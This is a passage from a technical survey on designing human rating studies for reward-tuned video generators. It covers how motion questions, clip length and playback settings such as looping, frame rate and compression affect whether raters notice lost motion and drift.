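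Wu and colleagues did not use Liu and colleagues' reward model to evaluate DenseDPO because it gives a single score for the smoothness and strength of motion, and they wanted to measure the two separately. In their user study, described earlier, they asked raters about temporal consistency and dynamic degree separately.

A stronger instruction about stillness may not solve the problem. Liu and colleagues' reward model receives written criteria with each clip, including one that calls for a low motion score if the clip is largely static or has little movement. Even so, its motion-quality score can still favour frozen clips.

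Some studies have no axis that penalises a clip for having less motion. Liu and colleagues compared their model with LiFT, another reward model. LiFT's nearest axis is "motion smoothness", which doesn't penalise a frozen clip because such a clip is perfectly smooth.

*Movie Gen* defines its axes more usefully. A win on motion completeness means the clip has more motion, even if that motion is distorted, too fast or unnatural. Motion naturalness covers limb movements, facial expressions and physical laws. Raters therefore know how to judge a clip of a runner with flailing limbs, which can win on completeness and lose on naturalness.

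The definition of completeness still has a weakness. It starts with whether a clip has "enough" motion, which depends on the scene, but then the clip with more motion wins. Raters judge completeness independently of the prompt, so a clip of a sleeping cat thrashing about would beat one of the cat lying still.

*One-Minute Video Generation with Test-Time Training* (2025) used four of Movie Gen's axes to evaluate one-minute cartoons. It dropped motion completeness on the assumption that all such videos are highly dynamic. A study of reward tuning can't assume this about the tuned model's clips, though it may be a fair assumption for lively cartoons.

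The table summarises how these questions would treat a tuned clip in which a runner has slowed to a jog but moves naturally.

| Source | Question or reason | Would the slower clip lose? |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Motion quality | Probably not, unless it was almost still |
| LiFT | Motion smoothness | No |
| *Movie Gen* | Motion completeness | Yes |
| *Movie Gen* | Motion naturalness | No |
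| Wu and colleagues | Dynamic degree | Yes |
| Girdhar and colleagues | Amount of motion, as a reason | Only if the rater preferred the faster clip |
| Wang and colleagues | Object motion, as a reason | Only if the rater preferred the faster clip |

### More motion or the right amount?

Questions about motion can be relative, where raters compare clips with each other ("Which clip moves more?"), or absolute, where they judge each clip against what the prompt requires ("Is the movement too slow, about right or too fast for this action?").

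Relative questions can't show whether less motion is a fault. Raters saw more motion in Kling's clips than in those of Meta's generator, which *Movie Gen* attributes to Kling occasionally producing unnaturally large, distorted movement. That may be right, since Kling's clips were also less consistent from frame to frame. But the difference could also have arisen because Meta's clips moved too little, and answers to the completeness question can't show which explanation is correct.

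In each row of the next table, a rater would correctly answer that the base model's clip moves more.

| Base model's clip | Tuned model's clip | What the absolute question shows |
|---|---|---|
| About right | Too slow | Tuning made the clip worse |
| Too fast | About right | Tuning made the clip better |
| About right | Slower, but still about right | No change |
| Too slow | Even slower | No change |

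The absolute question separates the harmful change in the first row from the improvement in the second. But it is less sensitive than the relative question, and with only three answers it would not detect the further slowdown in the last row. This may be one reason why *PhyMotion*'s raters judged few of the tuned model's clips too slow, despite the large fall in its dynamic degree. Five answers, from "much too slow" to "much too fast", would record smaller changes, but a study of lost motion still needs the relative question.

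An absolute question should mention the requested action, because slow motion can be correct, as it is for a sloth. In *Direct Motion Models for Assessing Generated Videos*, Allen, Doersch and colleagues (2025) had people rate the speed of objects and the camera, including whether the motion seemed slow. Speed ratings that cover both objects and the camera can also be ambiguous, for instance when the camera moves slowly past a sprinter.

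Speed and completeness are separate properties of a movement. A gymnast might perform a whole cartwheel slowly, or start one at normal speed and stop with her hands on the floor. *Video Models are Excellent Motion Models* (2026), which evaluates 3D character animation, asks raters about "action coverage" as well as naturalness, match to the prompt and visible artefacts. With a similar question about generated videos, raters could report that the second cartwheel was unfinished. Otherwise, they might say only that it moved at the right speed.

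### When raters credit a clip they like with everything

Raters may not judge motion independently of other qualities, even when a separate question asks about it. The halo effect described earlier could lead them to report more motion in a tuned model's clips because the picture looks better. The same annotators usually answer all the questions about a pair, as they did for Liu and colleagues.

*Movie Gen*'s results allow a rough check. For each of the four rival generators, the table gives the net win rate of Meta's generator.

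| Rival | Overall quality | Motion naturalness | Motion completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LumaLabs | +60.6 | +29.3 | +23.6 |
| Runway Gen3 | +35.0 | +19.3 | −1.7 |
| OpenAI Sora | +8.2 | +4.4 | +8.9 |
| Kling 1.5 | +3.9 | +0.5 | −10.0 |

Across these four comparisons, overall quality correlates at 0.99 with naturalness and 0.74 with completeness. Four points are too few for a precise estimate, and a high correlation doesn't prove a halo effect, since people may simply like natural movement. Raters also had instructions to consider naturalness, completeness and consistency when judging overall quality, which creates some correlation by itself. Still, the results suggest that raters can judge the amount of motion partly independently of how much they like a clip. The instruction to count even distorted movement may have helped.

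Forced choices can make the halo effect worse. Suppose that raters see no difference in motion in 60% of pairs but must choose a clip anyway, and that they pick the tuned model's cleaner clip 70% of the time. In the remaining pairs, the base model's clip moves more in 30% of the total and the tuned model's in 10%. The tuned model's share of all the answers is then

0.60 × 70% + 10% = 52%

so it appears to have slightly more motion, even though the base model moved more in three quarters of the pairs with a visible difference. An answer for "no visible difference" would avoid this. MotiF's rule against ties makes more sense for an overall preference, because there the researchers want to know which clip people like even if they like it only slightly.

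Asking each rater only one question should also help, because no earlier answer about picture quality can influence the answer about motion. A sharp picture could still sway the rater, however. To measure the effect of the other questions, researchers could have half the raters answer only the motion question and the other half answer every question about the same clips. If the tuned model did better on motion among the raters who answered every question, the extra questions would probably be influencing the answers.

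Researchers can also hide information that a question doesn't need. Liu and colleagues found that a common reward-model design gave the same video different visual-quality scores when they changed the prompt. They fixed this by arranging the input so that the model scored visual and motion quality without access to the prompt. Human raters don't need the prompt to decide which clip moves more, and without it they can't give a clip extra credit for matching the text.

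A more drastic option is to hide the original picture and show raters only the movement. *Video Models are Excellent Motion Models* shows all its animations on a common skeleton under the same rendering conditions, so raters can't favour a sharper face or better lighting. Researchers comparing a base model with its tuned version could reconstruct people's movements from both sets of clips and show them on the same plain figure. But reconstruction errors could add trembling or smooth it away, so this would work better alongside ratings of the original clips than as a replacement for them.

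### Why an overall question is still useful

Wang and colleagues chose a single overall preference because separate questions can give mixed results that lead to no clear conclusion. Movie Gen's comparison with Kling is a good example. If consistency, naturalness and completeness count equally, the average net win rate is

(13.5 + 0.5 − 10.0) / 3 ≈ +1.3

and Meta's generator comes out slightly ahead. If completeness counts twice as much as each of the other two, the average is about −1.5 and Kling comes out ahead. The ratings can't show which weighting is right.

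An overall preference question lets raters decide for themselves how much each flaw matters. Someone who would rather watch a slightly slow dancer than one with a melting hand can choose the first clip. If a developer wants to know which model people would prefer to use, the overall preference is more relevant than an average of separate ratings with invented weights.

The order of the questions can affect the answers. In *Movie Gen*, raters chose the better clip overall with the three aspects in mind, while Wang and colleagues asked for the overall preference first. Raters who have just compared the amount of motion may give it more weight than usual in their overall choice. If they choose an overall winner first, they may try to justify that choice in their later answers. Using different raters for the overall and motion questions avoids both problems.

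### A question set for detecting lost motion

The following question set combines the designs above and is not a published protocol. It divides raters into four groups so that no one answers both the overall question and the direct motion questions.

| Raters | What they see | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Both clips and the prompt | Which is the better video for this prompt? | Left or right |
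| Group A | Both clips and the prompt | What did each clip do better than the other? | Any of: picture quality, amount of movement, natural movement, match to the prompt, nothing |
| Group B | Both clips, without the prompt | In which clip does the main subject move more? | Left, right or no visible difference |
| Group C | One clip and the prompt | How much of the requested action happens? | All, part or none |
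| Group C | One clip and the prompt | How fast is the movement for this action? | Five answers from "much too slow" to "much too fast", or "no movement" |
| Group D | Both clips, without the prompt | In which clip does the movement look more natural? | Left, right or no visible difference |

Group A's second question extends JUICE by covering the rejected clip, so raters can report that that clip moved more. Group B's instructions should tell raters to count movement that looks wrong but ignore flicker, trembling and camera movement. For prompts that call for stillness, Group C could judge whether there is too little movement, about the right amount or too much.

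Suppose a team uses these questions for 200 prompts that call for motion, and the tuned model wins 60% of the overall choices. Group B sees more movement in the base model's clip for 90 prompts, more in the tuned model's clip for 40, and no difference for 70. Tuning has evidently reduced motion, but the team can't tell from these answers whether the reduction matters.

Group C's answers can show whether the reduction in motion is harmful. If the tuned model's clip is too slow or incomplete for 36 prompts where the base model's clip was fine, and the reverse is true for 14, tuning has caused a net loss on 22 prompts, or 11%. If the counts were 20 and 19, the reduction would be mostly harmless.

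The team can avoid an inconclusive result by choosing a rule before the study begins. For example, it might decide to reject any tuned model with a net loss on more than 5% of motion-demanding prompts, whatever its overall win rate. Under that rule, it would reject the model with an 11% loss even though raters preferred its clips.

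## Clip length and deterioration over time

Raters can only report faults that appear before a clip ends. A tuned model may animate a runner well for five seconds, then slow her to a standstill at second 8 or give her a different face by second 30. Raters who see only a five-second clip will miss these later faults. Longer clips expose this deterioration, but they also require each rater to summarise more changes in a single answer.

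### Why long clips lose quality or motion

Many long-video generators are autoregressive, meaning they make a few frames at a time and use earlier frames as context for the next ones. A slight error in a face or a colour becomes part of that context, so errors build up. The resulting gradual loss of identity, colour, detail or motion is called drift.

A common remedy is to keep the first few frames in the generator's memory throughout. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reward Forcing* that this reduces drift but makes later frames depend too heavily on the opening, so movement weakens and the picture sometimes jumps back to how it looked at the start. They tried a memory that gradually blends in newer frames, then added a reward for motion. The table shows the results. Each version apparently builds on the one above it.

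| Version | Drift (lower is steadier) | VBench dynamic degree |
|---|---|---|
| No memory of the first frames | 5.08 | 51.56 |
| First frames kept in memory | 2.65 | 35.15 |
| Memory updated with newer frames | 1.77 | 43.75 |
| Updated memory and motion reward | 2.51 | 64.06 |

Keeping the first frames halved the drift but cut the dynamic degree by 16 points. The motion reward raised the dynamic degree by 20 points but somewhat increased the drift.

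A generator can lower its drift score by moving less. Lu and colleagues divide a one-minute clip into 30 two-second segments, score the image quality of each, and take the standard deviation of the scores as the drift. If the five segments of a ten-second clip scored 70, 68, 72, 66 and 69, the drift would be 2.2. If the clip instead froze after the second segment, the scores might be 70, 68, 68, 68 and 68, and the drift would fall to 0.9.

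The motion reward was the motion-quality component of Liu and colleagues' reward model. It evidently helped here, although tuning on it slightly reduced motion in *PhyMotion*. But the generator was trained to make five-second clips, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that current reward models handle long-range dependencies poorly. A reward can therefore rise during tuning while the later parts of long clips get worse.

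Fine-tuning without a reward can also damage long-range motion. *SHIFT* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that image-to-video generators often lose motion strength and long-term dynamics when developers fine-tune them on real videos, even as their pictures get sharper. Wu and colleagues, however, saw hardly any loss when they fine-tuned a text-to-video generator on real videos. As a remedy, Ye and colleagues use one reward for movement between neighbouring frames and another for the paths that points follow through the whole clip, because a generator can do well on the first and still fail on the second.

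### Two studies of the same generators

People can rate a generator highly for consistency even when its videos barely move, and a separate question about stillness can reveal this. In *Mode Seeking meets Mean Seeking for Fast Long Video Generation*, Cai, Nie and colleagues (2026) had 31 people rate clips of 30 and 60 seconds for consistency and, separately, for "static artifacts". The generators included LongLive, which keeps its first frames in memory, and Self Forcing, which doesn't. For the 30-second clips, LongLive scored much higher than Self Forcing on consistency (3.27 against 1.75) but worse on static artefacts (4.03 against 2.82, where lower is better).

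Lu and colleagues compared the same two generators with CausVid and their own generator. Twenty people each watched 20 groups of four clips. The clips were probably about a minute long, like those in the paper's other long-video tests. People scored each whole clip from 1 to 4 on three questions. The last column gives an automatic measure of motion from the paper's one-minute tests.

| Generator | Consistency | Dynamic complexity | Overall | VBench dynamic degree |
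|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self Forcing | 1.19 | 1.75 | 1.27 | 54.94 |
| CausVid | 1.81 | 1.73 | 1.87 | 27.55 |
| LongLive | 2.79 | 2.38 | 2.75 | 35.54 |
| Reward Forcing | 3.60 | 3.72 | 3.75 | 66.95 |

In this study, raters scored LongLive higher than Self Forcing for dynamics, although LongLive's measured motion was lower. This is probably because "dynamic complexity" covered how natural, rich and engaging the movement was, and a clip that has badly deteriorated by second 40 is unlikely to score well on that, however much it moves. Cai and colleagues asked directly about stillness, so their results revealed LongLive's low motion.

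Reward Forcing's lead is too large to be due to chance, but it doesn't show what the motion reward contributed, because raters never saw the version trained without that reward. The averages also imply 355 ratings for each generator on each question rather than the expected 400, so about a ninth of the ratings are apparently missing.

### What other long-video studies asked

Most other recent human studies of long clips test generators that were distilled or given a better memory, not tuned on rewards. They are still useful because raters face the same problem.

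In *Prospective Forcing* (2026), 59 people compared 30-second clips and chose a winner separately for visual quality, long-term consistency and dynamics. An early version of the paper's generator significantly beat LongLive on dynamics, but not on visual quality or consistency. Without the dynamics question, the study would have found no clear difference between the two generators.

*In-Distribution Forcing for Long Video Generation at Test Time* (2026) also asked about dynamic degree separately from flicker, overall preference and three kinds of consistency. *Recency Forcing* (2026) asked 23 people which clip had "more natural and convincing motion dynamics", so they could have chosen a slow but graceful clip.

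Several studies had no motion question at all:

- *Infinity-RoPE* (2025) asked how good each long video was overall and how consistent it stayed from start to end. Cai and colleagues' raters later gave this generator a poor static-artefact score of 4.12.
- *Streaming Autoregressive Video Generation via Diagonal Distillation* (2026) asked 93 people about visual quality, faithfulness to the text and long-term consistency in clips of up to 45 seconds.
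- *FrameMorrow* (2026) compared three generators with and without a new way of choosing which past frames to remember. Raters found the new version more consistent in 62.7% of comparisons and the original in 16.7%, with the rest tied. They also gave an overall preference, but nobody asked whether the new version moved less.

Clip length can change which generator raters prefer. In *Echo-Infinity* (Bian, Xue and colleagues, 2026), 30 people chose the best of five clips by overall quality and match to the prompt. With 30-second clips, they chose Memorize-and-Generate 14.7% of the time and Infinity-RoPE 5.1%. With 240-second clips, the order reversed, to 2.1% and 14.1%. The prompts also differed between the two tests, so length may not be the only cause, but *Echo-Infinity* reports severe degradation in Memorize-and-Generate's longer clips.

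Raters watched the 30-second clips in full, but had to watch at least 60 seconds of the 240-second clips, including early and late parts. A rater who watched the minimum would have missed three quarters of the video. This is a sensible way to save time when looking for gradual drift, but raters could easily miss a ten-second freeze in the middle.

Few human evaluations cover long clips from reward-tuned generators. *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (2025) describes a generator tuned with GRPO on several rewards, but presents its long videos in a section of examples, separate from its benchmarks. Such examples can show that a generator can make a good long clip, but they don't show how often it does.

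### What one label hides

For DenseDPO, Wu and colleagues had people compare pairs of five-second clips second by second. In more than 60% of the pairs, each clip was better at some moments and worse at others.

DenseDPO's segment labels seem to help because they record when each clip was better, rather than because labellers judge short segments more carefully. Wu and colleagues tested this by combining the segment labels for each pair into one label by majority vote and tuning a generator on the result. It performed almost exactly like the one tuned on ordinary whole-clip labels, with VisionReward dynamic scores of 0.645 and 0.652 respectively.

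They also tested different segment lengths, using 5,000 labelled pairs for each. The table gives VisionReward scores for the tuned generators.

| Segment length | Visual quality | Temporal consistency | Dynamic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 0.326 | 0.601 | 0.643 |
| 1 second | 0.305 | 0.589 | 0.655 |
| 2 seconds | 0.291 | 0.557 | 0.623 |

One-second segments gave better results than two-second ones on all ten measures in the paper. Half-second segments did about as well as one-second segments but cost twice as much to label. Wu and colleagues suspect that half a second is too short to judge how a clip changes over time. A half-second segment of their videos has about 12 frames, which is enough to spot a melted hand but not to tell a slow cartwheel from a normal one. Even a one-second segment usually cuts a cartwheel short, so segment labels cannot show whether the action was completed.

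Automatic judges also do worse on longer clips. VisionReward agreed with people's choices on 72.45% of one-second segments but only 62.11% of five-second clips. The two tests used different label sets (segment labels on 10,000 pairs and whole-clip labels on 30,000), so part of the drop could come from whole-clip labels being harder to match. GPT o3 was tested two ways on the whole-clip labels alone, which avoids this problem. It agreed with 53.45% of them when it judged each clip in one go and 70.59% when it judged one-second segments and took a majority vote.

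Segment labels are harder to use when comparing a base model with its tuned version. Wu and colleagues' pairs came from the same real video, so both clips showed the same part of the action at each second. Independently generated clips aren't aligned this way. A dancer may jump in the first second of one clip and the fourth second of the other, so it makes more sense to have raters judge the segments of each clip separately.

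Raters who label a clip segment by segment can also miss gradual drift. If a woman's face changes slightly every second, each segment looks fine by itself, even though she looks like a different person by second 10. Raters need to see both the beginning and the end of the clip to notice the change.

### How viewers sum up a changing clip

Television engineers have studied how people judge video whose quality varies, though they looked at compression and transmission faults, such as blocky pictures, rather than generated content. Aldridge, Davidoff and colleagues (1995) took up the problem in *Recency effect in the subjective assessment of digitally-coded television pictures* because digital coding could distort scenes with a lot of movement, and the standard ten-second test clips were poorly suited to assessing quality that changed over time.

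Viewers tend to give more weight to faults near the end of a clip, which is known as the recency effect. In tests with 30-second sequences, ratings differed by about half a point on a five-point scale depending on whether the same fault came in the first or the last ten seconds. Viewers also tend to give extra weight to the worst moment and too little to how long a fault lasts.

Hamberg and de Ridder, in *Time-varying Image Quality*, modelled the overall rating as a non-linear average of the quality at each moment, with weights that shrink exponentially the further back a moment lies. They tested the model on a three-minute video, using overall ratings of segments that lasted 10, 30, 60 and 180 seconds. A simplified version of the weight is

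weight = e^(−a/τ)

where a is the number of seconds between the moment and the end of the clip, and τ sets how quickly memory fades. Suppose that τ is 5 seconds (an invented value) and a ten-second clip is frozen for six seconds. The frozen part gets 81% of the total weight if it comes last but only 36% if it comes first.

It is uncertain whether raters of generated video behave this way. A face that turns into someone else's near the end may well spoil the whole clip. But a freeze at the end can look like a natural finish, especially after a completed jump, so raters might forgive it more readily than the model predicts. More recent work on conventional video hasn't settled how viewers form an overall rating. Talens-Noguera, Zhang and Liu (2015) had 30 people score 120 stimuli, including 84 videos with time-varying distortion, because the effect was still poorly understood. Dutta, Gizlice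 and colleagues (2026) have since tried to identify the "dominant points" that shape an overall rating.

Another approach is to record judgements while the video plays. ITU-R BT.500, the international recommendation for testing television pictures, includes a method in which viewers move a slider as the quality changes. In *Continuous Assessment of Image Quality*, a computer recorded the slider's position about once a second, and viewers tracked changes in quality almost instantly.

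Listeners in *Instantaneous and Overall Judgements for Time-Varying Speech Quality* took about 10 seconds to respond to a large drop in quality and 30 seconds for an improvement. If raters of generated video were that slow, a ten-second clip would be over before they moved the slider in response to a freeze. Sliders are therefore more promising for clips of a minute or longer. The question also has to mention movement, because raters may give a sharp frozen picture a high rating for picture quality.

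### A clip that freezes after four seconds

Suppose the prompt is "a man jogs along a beach" and both clips last ten seconds. In the base model's clip, he jogs throughout, but one hand is deformed for the last three seconds. In the tuned model's clip, he jogs without artefacts for four seconds and then freezes. The table shows what careful raters would probably record under each design.

| Design | Question | Probable record |
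|---|---|---|
| Whole-clip verdict | Which clip is better? | Either clip |
| Whole-clip verdict | Which clip stays more consistent? | Tuned model |
| Whole-clip verdict | In which clip does the man move more? | Base model |
| One-second segments | Does he jog in this segment? | Base: yes in all ten. Tuned: yes in four, no in six |
| One-second segments | Is there a visible deformity? | Base: yes in the last three. Tuned: none |
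| First against last two seconds | In which part does he move more? | Base: no difference. Tuned: the first part |
| Marking the moment | Press the button if he stops moving | Base: no press. Tuned: a press soon after second 4 |

Raters' answers to the whole-clip question about movement reveal the loss, but they would be the same if the man had jogged slowly for all ten seconds. Segment labels and marked moments show that he stopped. The segment question about deformities doesn't measure this and makes the tuned model look better, so splitting a clip into segments helps only if raters are asked about movement.

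Researchers can also lose the information when they combine segment labels. If the man froze after second 6 instead of second 4, a majority vote would record that he was jogging. It is better to report the number of frozen seconds, or the share of clips with at least one frozen second.

Comparing the first and last parts takes little time, since raters watch only four seconds of each clip, and it suits gradual changes of face or colour as well as lost motion. Showing the two parts in random order keeps raters from assuming that the later one is worse. But raters will miss a freeze in the middle and find no change in a clip that never moved. The comparison also works best with continuous actions such as jogging, because a person would normally stand still after finishing a short action such as a cartwheel.

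Asking raters to mark the moment a clip deteriorates takes longer, because they have to watch the whole clip, and they press the button slightly late. But the marked times show how the risk of deterioration grows with clip length. Suppose raters mark a freeze in 4 of 100 tuned clips by second 5, in 30 by second 10 and in 55 by second 30. A study with five-second clips would have found only the first four freezes.

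The base model needs the same test, because its clips may deteriorate too. If 50 of its 100 clips also froze by second 30, tuning would account for little of the problem. If only 10 did, the tuned model would have a serious fault that barely showed in five-second clips.

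## How the clips are played and placed on screen

A web page can greatly change what raters see without altering the clips themselves. It can make a jogger stutter by repeating frames, shrink a flickering face until raters miss the flicker, or hide a late freeze by letting raters vote before the clip ends. Researchers have measured few of these effects on generated video, so much of the advice has to come from how players and displays work, or from television research, in which viewers often compare a clean clip with a damaged copy.

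### Side by side or one after the other

Several of the studies described so far, including *PhyMotion* and *Movie Gen*, showed the two clips side by side. This suits questions about the amount of motion, because raters don't have to remember how fast the last clip moved. Suppose each clip shows a jogger who should take 160 steps a minute, but one jogger moves at 90% of that speed. After five seconds, the slower jogger is more than a step behind. A viewer who sees both at once could notice them falling out of rhythm, which is harder when the clips play one after the other.

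Two clips played together have to start at the same moment. If one loads half a second late, it shows a motionless first frame while the other is already moving, and a rater might mistake the delay for freezing. A web page can avoid this by loading both files fully before playing either.

The likely drawback of playing two clips side by side is divided attention. People see fine detail only near the point they are looking at, and a two-frame flicker at 24 frames a second lasts 83 milliseconds. A viewer who splits their time evenly has about a 50% chance of looking at the other clip when the flicker happens. They would probably still notice strong flicker across the whole picture, but they might miss a brief pulse in the texture of a face.

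*Detection of artifacts in clean and corrupted video pairs* (Williams, Evdokimov and colleagues, 2025), the one direct comparison in hand, found no such disadvantage. Five people marked ghosting, compression faults and added noise while watching the clips side by side, switching between them, or using a split screen with a movable seam. They found about 25% of the corrupted pixels with every display. Side-by-side viewing did make them scan more of the screen, which fits the idea of divided attention. But an experiment with five people could easily miss a modest difference, and it didn't test lost motion.

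Television standards allow both arrangements. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) sets out test methods in P.910, in full ITU's *Subjective video quality assessment methods for multimedia applications* (2023). One of them is comparison category rating. As NTIA, a US telecommunications agency, describes it, viewers watch two versions of the same source clip in random order and rate the second against the first. P.910 lists side-by-side and split-screen display among the acceptable changes to this method. (ITU's 2026 edition replaced the 2023 one in July, so anyone designing a study now should check the new text.)

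Not all of these options suit generated video. Switching between two versions of the same clip makes small differences stand out because everything else stays in place. But a base model and its tuned version may put a dancer in different rooms. Switching would then change the whole picture, and a movable seam would join two unrelated scenes. Starting both models from the same noise may keep the layouts similar enough for switching to help, but researchers should check this on their own clips.

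The position and order of clips can also influence viewers' answers. In *A Comparison of Subjective Picture Quality Evaluation Methods for Different Television Systems*, Narita and Sugiura (2000) compared showing a pair simultaneously on two monitors with showing one item after the other on a single monitor. They concluded that using two monitors had merits and drawbacks, and that the way a pair is presented may affect viewers' scores, so they recommended showing each pair twice, with the order or position reversed the second time.

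If raters who see no difference pick the left clip 60% of the time, a tuned model that always appears on the left would win 60% of comparisons against an identical copy of itself. Random placement removes this advantage on average, and most online studies do nothing more. Repeating some of the pairs with the sides swapped also lets researchers measure the bias, but it requires extra ratings.

### Looping and replay

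Short clips often play in a loop. When a nearly still clip restarts, the join is hard to see because the last frame closely resembles the first. But if a clip shows a jogger crossing half the picture, he jumps back to where he began at each restart. A five-second clip looped for 30 seconds restarts five times, and a rater might count the jumps as a fault in consistency or smoothness.

Looping may therefore favour a tuned model that has lost motion. This effect is inferred, not measured, and looping could instead favour the moving clip if the repeated jump draws attention to how far the jogger has moved. Li and colleagues used looping clips in their study of edited videos, and raters overwhelmingly preferred the moving originals to versions with repeated frames. But those versions kept the original's movement from start to finish, only in coarser steps, so both clips jumped by nearly the same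 amount when they looped. The result is weak evidence on whether a visible jump makes raters less likely to choose a moving clip.

A team could show a half-second of plain grey between plays to separate the end of the clip from its beginning, and tell raters in the instructions that the restart isn't a fault. To test whether looping matters, the team could show half its raters a continuous loop and the other half a loop with the grey gap. If the tuned model did better with the continuous loop, the jump at the restart would probably be responsible.

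Replay also changes which faults people find. Suppose a rater has an independent 40% chance of noticing a brief flicker each time the clip plays. The chance of noticing it is then 40% after one play and 1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78% after three. Two studies of identical clips could report very different amounts of flicker only because one allowed more plays.

The number of replays could also tilt an overall preference. Raters can usually tell on the first viewing that one dancer moves more, but they may need several viewings to notice a bent finger or a brief flicker. If the livelier clip has more of these faults, each replay makes the stiller clip look better by comparison. No experiment here confirms this effect, but the possibility is a good reason to give every rater the same number of plays.

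Television tests differ in whether viewers control replay. The Video Quality Experts Group's *Subjective Test Plan* (1999) fixed the procedure in advance, and viewers could vote once the second clip began its second showing. SAMVIQ lets viewers play each clip several times. ITU (2023) includes SAMVIQ in BT.500, its standard for television pictures, but P.910 lists a "watch again" option among the "controversial changes" to its own methods. If raters control replay, the page should record how often each clip played.

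### Viewing time and player controls

A minimum viewing time stops raters from voting after seeing only the first frame. Li and colleagues required at least five seconds for each video. But if two clips play side by side and both timers run at once, a rater can meet such a rule in five seconds while looking at each clip for only half that time.

The minimum viewing time should also depend on the length of the clip, since five seconds covers all of a five-second clip but only half of a ten-second one. For side-by-side display, two complete plays are a sensible minimum because raters can then watch each clip once in full. Long clips need a compromise, such as the 60-second rule that Bian and colleagues applied to four-minute videos.

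Researchers should probably disable pausing when they ask raters for an overall preference or about movement. Raters can't see flicker or slow motion in a paused clip, but they have time to check details such as the number of fingers. Movement tends to cause blur and distorted limbs, so inspecting single frames closely is likely to bias raters against the clip with more movement.

Scrubbing (dragging the playback position back and forth) helps raters spot drift because they can jump between a clip's first and last seconds. But it also lets them play an action at any speed, so it doesn't belong in a test of pacing.

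Slow playback has a similar trade-off. At half speed, the 83-millisecond flicker lasts 167 milliseconds and is easier to spot, but a sprint generated at normal speed looks like slow motion. Raters could still tell which of two equally slowed clips has more motion, but they couldn't reliably judge whether either moves at the right speed. A study can use slow playback in a separate search for artefacts, done either by the same raters after they have answered the questions about motion or by different raters.

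### Frame rate

Generators produce video at different frame rates, so the player has to account for each clip's rate. A five-second clip at 8 frames per second has 40 frames. If the player shows them at 24 frames per second without conversion, the clip lasts 1.7 seconds and all its motion is three times too fast.

The simplest conversion repeats frames. To show the 8-frame-a-second clip at 24 frames a second, the software shows each frame three times. This restores the correct duration and average speed, but the picture still changes only eight times a second. The table shows the effect on a jogger who crosses the picture at 192 pixels a second.

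| Original frames per second | Times each frame appears at 24 frames a second | Time between changes | Size of each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 125 ms | 24 pixels |
| 12 | 2 | 83 ms | 16 pixels |
| 16 | 1 and 2 in turn | 42 and 83 ms in turn | 12 pixels |
| 24 | 1 | 42 ms | 8 pixels |

The 8 fps clip of the jogger visibly stutters next to a 24 fps clip. Most of that stutter was there before the conversion, because eight frames a second looks choppy on any screen. The frames of the 16 fps clip originally changed at even intervals, but the conversion adds an uneven rhythm that wasn't in the generator's output.

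Raters may mark clips down heavily for such stutter. When Li and colleagues kept every second frame and showed it twice, people chose the untouched clip in 96% of votes. For originals at 24 frames a second, the altered clips would look like those in the 12-frame row of the table, and clips in the 8-frame row would look worse. The team made the altered clips to imitate suppressed motion, so applying the result to frame-rate conversion is an inference, but it suggests that a difference in frame rate alone could decide a comparison between two generators.

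A base model and its tuned version normally have the same frame rate, which makes the comparison fairer, but a low frame rate may still make the clip with less motion look smoother, even when both clips went through the same conversion. The faster an object moves, the farther it shifts between frames. If tuning halves the jogger's speed, at 8 frames a second he moves 12 pixels between frames instead of 24, and he appears to stutter less.

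Software can also interpolate, creating new frames between the existing ones. This makes motion smoother, but blending two neighbouring frames can give a fast-moving arm a double outline, and more sophisticated methods can bend it. Interpolation may also soften the flicker and jitter that the study is trying to detect. The ITU's *Methodologies for the subjective assessment of the quality of television images* (BT.500, 2023) requires frame-rate conversion and scaling to avoid introducing artefacts, and interpolation of generated video can't be relied on to meet that requirement.

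Lowering every clip to the slowest frame rate can put models with high frame rates at a disadvantage, which is why *Rethinking Human Evaluation Protocol for Text-to-Video Models* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) rejects a uniform rate. This objection holds if the study is meant to find out which product people would rather use, since smoothness is part of the product. A team that wants to know whether one generator renders movement better than another may still need a common rate. It could show a sample of pairs at both their original rates and the common rate to see whether the winner changes.

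### Duration, size and compression

The two clips in a pair should be the same length. A longer clip has more time to finish an action and more time to develop artefacts. If the lengths differ and both clips loop, they drift out of step after the first play. Trimming the longer clip solves this but can remove the landing from a cartwheel, so raters who judge whether the action was completed need the full clip.

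A clip's size on screen affects how visible its details are. Zhang and colleagues compared five generators whose clips came in different sizes, and scaled them all to the same height. This preserves each clip's proportions but gives a widescreen clip 78% more area than a square one. They avoided cropping, which they say can make it harder to judge whether a clip matches its prompt. Cropping can also remove a runner's feet, so raters can't see whether the feet slide.

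Showing clips side by side makes each one smaller. BT.500 defines a design viewing distance, at which neighbouring pixels are one sixtieth of a degree apart, roughly the limit of normal eyesight. For a picture 720 pixels high, that distance is 4.8 times the picture's height. On a laptop screen 34 cm wide, two widescreen clips can each be at most about 9.6 cm tall, so the design distance is 46 cm. A rater who sits 55 cm away can't quite make out the finest detail, and so may miss subtle texture flicker.

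A single clip that fills the same screen is about 19 cm tall and has a design distance of 92 cm, so the rater sits much closer than that. Movement in a larger player also covers more of the rater's field of vision, which should make small differences in motion easier to see. This is the best argument for using both arrangements, with side-by-side pairs for judging which clip moves more and single, full-width clips for finding flicker.

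Online raters use their own screens, and BT.500 warns that different displays give different impressions of quality. Both clips in a pair appear on the same display, so neither gains an advantage, but small faults are harder to see on a phone. Researchers can exclude phones and set a minimum window size.

Compression can make clips with more movement look worse. Video files save space by storing changes between frames, so a clip with little movement needs less data. If both clips are compressed to the same low data rate, the still one looks clean and the one with more movement may turn blocky. It is safer to compress clips to the same visual quality and let the file sizes differ. Somebody should also compare a few of the compressed clips that have the fastest movement with their originals.

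If a generator produces sound, footsteps can make a weak running motion seem more energetic. Muting both clips lets raters judge only the picture. Watermarks can reveal which company made a clip, but cropping them out also removes part of the scene. Covering the same area in both clips is fairer, as long as nothing important happens there. Neither problem usually arises when a base model is compared with its tuned version.

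### What studies disclose

Most published studies give too little detail for another team to rebuild what raters saw. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 89 papers on video generation, of which 44 used only automatic measures and 45 included human evaluation. Only nine papers described the annotation interface, at most one in five of those with human evaluation, and none shared its code. Even a description of the interface may omit whether clips looped.

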